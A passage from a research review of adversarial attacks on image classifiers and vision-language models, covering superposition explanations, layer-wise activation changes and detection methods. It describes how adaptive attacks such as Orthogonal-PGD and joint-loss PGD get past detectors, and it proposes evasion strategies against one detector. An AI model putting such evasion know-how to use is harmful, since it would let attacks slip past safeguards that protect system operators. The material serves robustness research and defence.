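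A perturbation can have a high fooling rate without sending every image to one class. FG-UAP fools AlexNet on 97.77% of images, though only about a third of them end up in the same class. On GoogLeNet, a larger share ends up in one class, but the attack fools fewer images.

Ye and colleagues also measured neural collapse as the ratio of feature spread within classes to feature spread between classes. The ratio was lower for perturbed images than for clean ones, which they interpret as stronger collapse. However, they grouped the perturbed images by predicted class, and images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features anyway. In addition, only about 3,300 of the 50,000 perturbed images on VGG16 fall outside the dominant class, or roughly three for each remaining class, which is too few to estimate spread well. The result would be more convincing if they had also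 grouped the clean images by predicted class and compared only classes with enough images. The label dominance figures are stronger evidence that the features gather in one region.

### Counting active features

Another way to describe an activation is to list the concepts it represents. Many interpretability researchers think networks represent each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions aren't all at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that activating one concept slightly activates others.

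An attacker could raise the reading along a target direction by activating many other directions that each overlap with it slightly. If 100 directions each have a cosine of 0.05 with the target, activating one at strength 0.2 adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but activating all 100 at that strength adds 1.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for signs of this in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They counted how many of these directions were active for clean and perturbed images, with 100,000 images per condition. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD.

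| Position in ResNet18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 × |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 × |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 × |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 × |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 × |

FGSM has its largest effect early and almost none at the last stage. PGD's effect is modest until the last stage, where the count nearly triples. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack is better at exploiting interference that accumulates through the layers.

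The count is an indirect measure of interference. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may use more entries for any unfamiliar activation, whether or not the original network had those concepts in superposition. Unusual but harmless images, such as heavily blurred photographs, would be a good control. If they also tripled the count at stage 4, we could learn little about attacks from the rise.

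### A large change may not be the cause

Every successful perturbation has to change the last-layer feature, so finding a change there doesn't favour one explanation of the attack over another. The change should also grow with depth whenever the predicted class changes, because later layers respond more strongly to whatever distinguishes the classes. Such measurements show where large changes accompany a successful attack, but they don't show that those changes caused the error, since much of the change may have no effect on later layers.

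Comparing successful and failed perturbations from the same attack, with the same budget, would help test whether the size of the turn in the activation explains success. If both turn the activation equally far, the size of the turn can't explain why some succeed and others fail. An experiment that changes the suspected cause would be a better test.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested attacks on small artificial networks in which they controlled the amount of superposition by narrowing a layer. All 1,000 attack attempts failed when the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own perpendicular direction. PGD succeeded when the layer was too narrow for this, and its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the layer's geometry.

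Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers. For an attack that moves an image from class s to class t, the theory predicts that the score of any other class c will change in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s), where each w is a class's weight vector. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the inserted layer was 2 units wide, but only 0.16 when it was 10 units wide. Compressing ten classes into two units also reduced accuracy on clean images to 58.7%, so the strongest result comes from an unusually poor classifier. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. Gorton and Lewis are similarly cautious about ordinary networks, in which nobody can yet vary superposition directly.

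*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) retrained selected layers on perturbed images. Retraining the early layers was both necessary and sufficient to make the networks robust. So the largest changes in activations may appear near the output even though the weakness that allows them is in much earlier layers. Retraining the early layers also changes the input to every later layer, so this result doesn't prove that the early layers alone cause the errors. But it is a good reason not to choose a layer to attack or defend just because its activations change the most.

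### Detecting an attack without the clean image

All the cosines above compare a perturbed image with its clean original. A defender has only the incoming image, so a detector needs another standard for what is normal.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use the network's own consistency as the standard for detection. They first measured how a change grows between layers. If dₖ is the squared Euclidean change at layer k divided by the number of values there, the growth at the next step is about dₖ₊₁ / dₖ. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, 87.5% of attacked images had at least one step with more growth than harmless changes normally produce, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as a flip or random noise. Under attack, the largest growth ratio was on average 70% of the sum of the ratios over all steps.

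Their detector turns this into two tests that need only the image received:

- Small added networks, trained on clean images, predict the activations of earlier layers from the last-layer feature. Large prediction errors, especially at a few layers, suggest an attack.
- The detector slightly transforms the image in ways learned from clean data. A prediction that changes a lot relative to the activations is suspicious.

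The combined score flags images that are unusual on either test. Yun and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.85% for FGSM, 99.99% for AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks) and 95.95% for Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On ImageNet it was 97.60% for FGSM and 99.99% for PGD.

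Attacks work much better when the attacker knows the detector. The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly before the attack and on which an attack with a budget of 8/255 either failed to change the prediction or was detected. The columns show results for two alarm settings.

| Attack | Flags 5% of clean images | Flags 50% of clean images |
|---|---|---|
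| SimBA, queries the classifier only | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Orthogonal-PGD, avoids the detector | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| PGD on the label loss and detector score together | 20.7–23.4% | 68.5–74.8% |

The last attack beats the system on more than three-quarters of images at the more realistic setting, even though its two objectives conflict. On successful PGD images, the gradient for causing an error and the gradient for passing the first test had a median cosine of −0.76. Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the last row's 5% figure to about 93%, so the detector may be more useful as an addition to a robust classifier than as a replacement for one.

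In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) detect perturbed images by comparing each image with the network's classes. They record each class's average activation at several layers, which gives the class a path through the network. For a new image, they take the cosine between its activation and each class's average at each layer, then combine the cosines across layers into a score for each class. The detector flags the image if its highest score is below 0.6855. The idea is that a perturbed image starts on its original class's path and ends on another's, so it fits neither path well.

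On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Sun and colleagues' method detected 80.28% of attacked images on a ResNet-20, and its reported detection accuracy on a ResNet-18 was 82.8%. They chose the threshold by comparing clean and attacked images, so the method uses some information about the attack. It also flags many clean images. The system reclassifies flagged images using the middle layers, which lowered ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 92.0% to 82.8%. Since unflagged images keep their original prediction, it must have flagged at least 9% of the clean ones.

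Sun and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the detector. Such an attacker could add the detector's score to the loss and pull the activations towards a wrong class's average at every layer. Sabour and colleagues' attack already pulls activations this way at a single layer, though matching every layer within the same perturbation budget would be harder.

### Whether a last-layer cosine loss is easier to detect

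Nobody appears to have tested whether detection methods work on perturbations trained with a cosine loss on hidden activations. The attacks in both detection studies use the classifier's outputs, and neither study includes this kind of loss.

The cosine loss may leave clearer traces. On a collapsed classifier, Su and colleagues found that a label loss moved features close to another class's mean, where they would look fairly normal. The cosine loss doesn't push features toward any class's mean, so it could leave them far from every class, which a detector like Sun and colleagues' might detect if it included the last layer. The cosine loss might also do badly on Yun and colleagues' first test, because turning the last-layer feature a long way without a matching change in earlier layers should make those layers harder to predict from that feature.

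A defender could also detect a universal perturbation without looking at activations, by counting how often the network predicts each class. If 1% of the images sent to VGG16 carried FG-UAP's perturbation, the share classified as "brain coral" would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. The count would reveal the attack after enough images, but it wouldn't protect the first few.

The features of images perturbed by FG-UAP gather together. If they gather near the features of ordinary images of the dominant class, a test based on distance from class averages would miss them. Measuring the angle between the perturbed features and the mean feature of that class's clean images would show whether this happens in each network.

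It also isn't clear that a detector should use the layer under attack. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found that the deepest layers separated perturbed from clean images best, while Sun and colleagues left out the last layers because perturbed images already resemble the wrong class there. The autoencoder method checks whether an activation looks like ordinary data, whereas Sun and colleagues check how well it fits a class.

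The closest test of target layers and detection uses attacks that pull an image's features towards those of another image. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) adds sparse autoencoders to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It picks the 256 dictionary entries that a known attack activates most, then flags images that activate unusually many of them. It sets the detection threshold with a target of flagging 2% of clean images.

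When the detector was trained on one attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on a newer one, M-Attack, its detection rate depended heavily on which layer it used. On a standard set of photographs, it caught 91% of attacked images using the first block of the vision encoder, but only 35% using the projector that feeds the language model. On medical images, the figures were 83% and 30%. According to the paper, this is because different attacks leave similar fine textures but change the overall features differently. With three layers combined, the detector caught 99% of the attacked photographs and 90% of the attacked medical images.

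If the same holds for the cosine loss, moving the loss to the last layer wouldn't hide the traces in the first layer. A fair experiment would attack one classifier with a label loss and with the last-layer cosine loss, adjust the two attacks until they fool it equally often within the same budget, and run both sets of images through the same detectors. It should then give each attacker the detector's gradients, because the results on *A Few Large Shifts* suggest that a detector's advantage over an attacker unaware of it could disappear.
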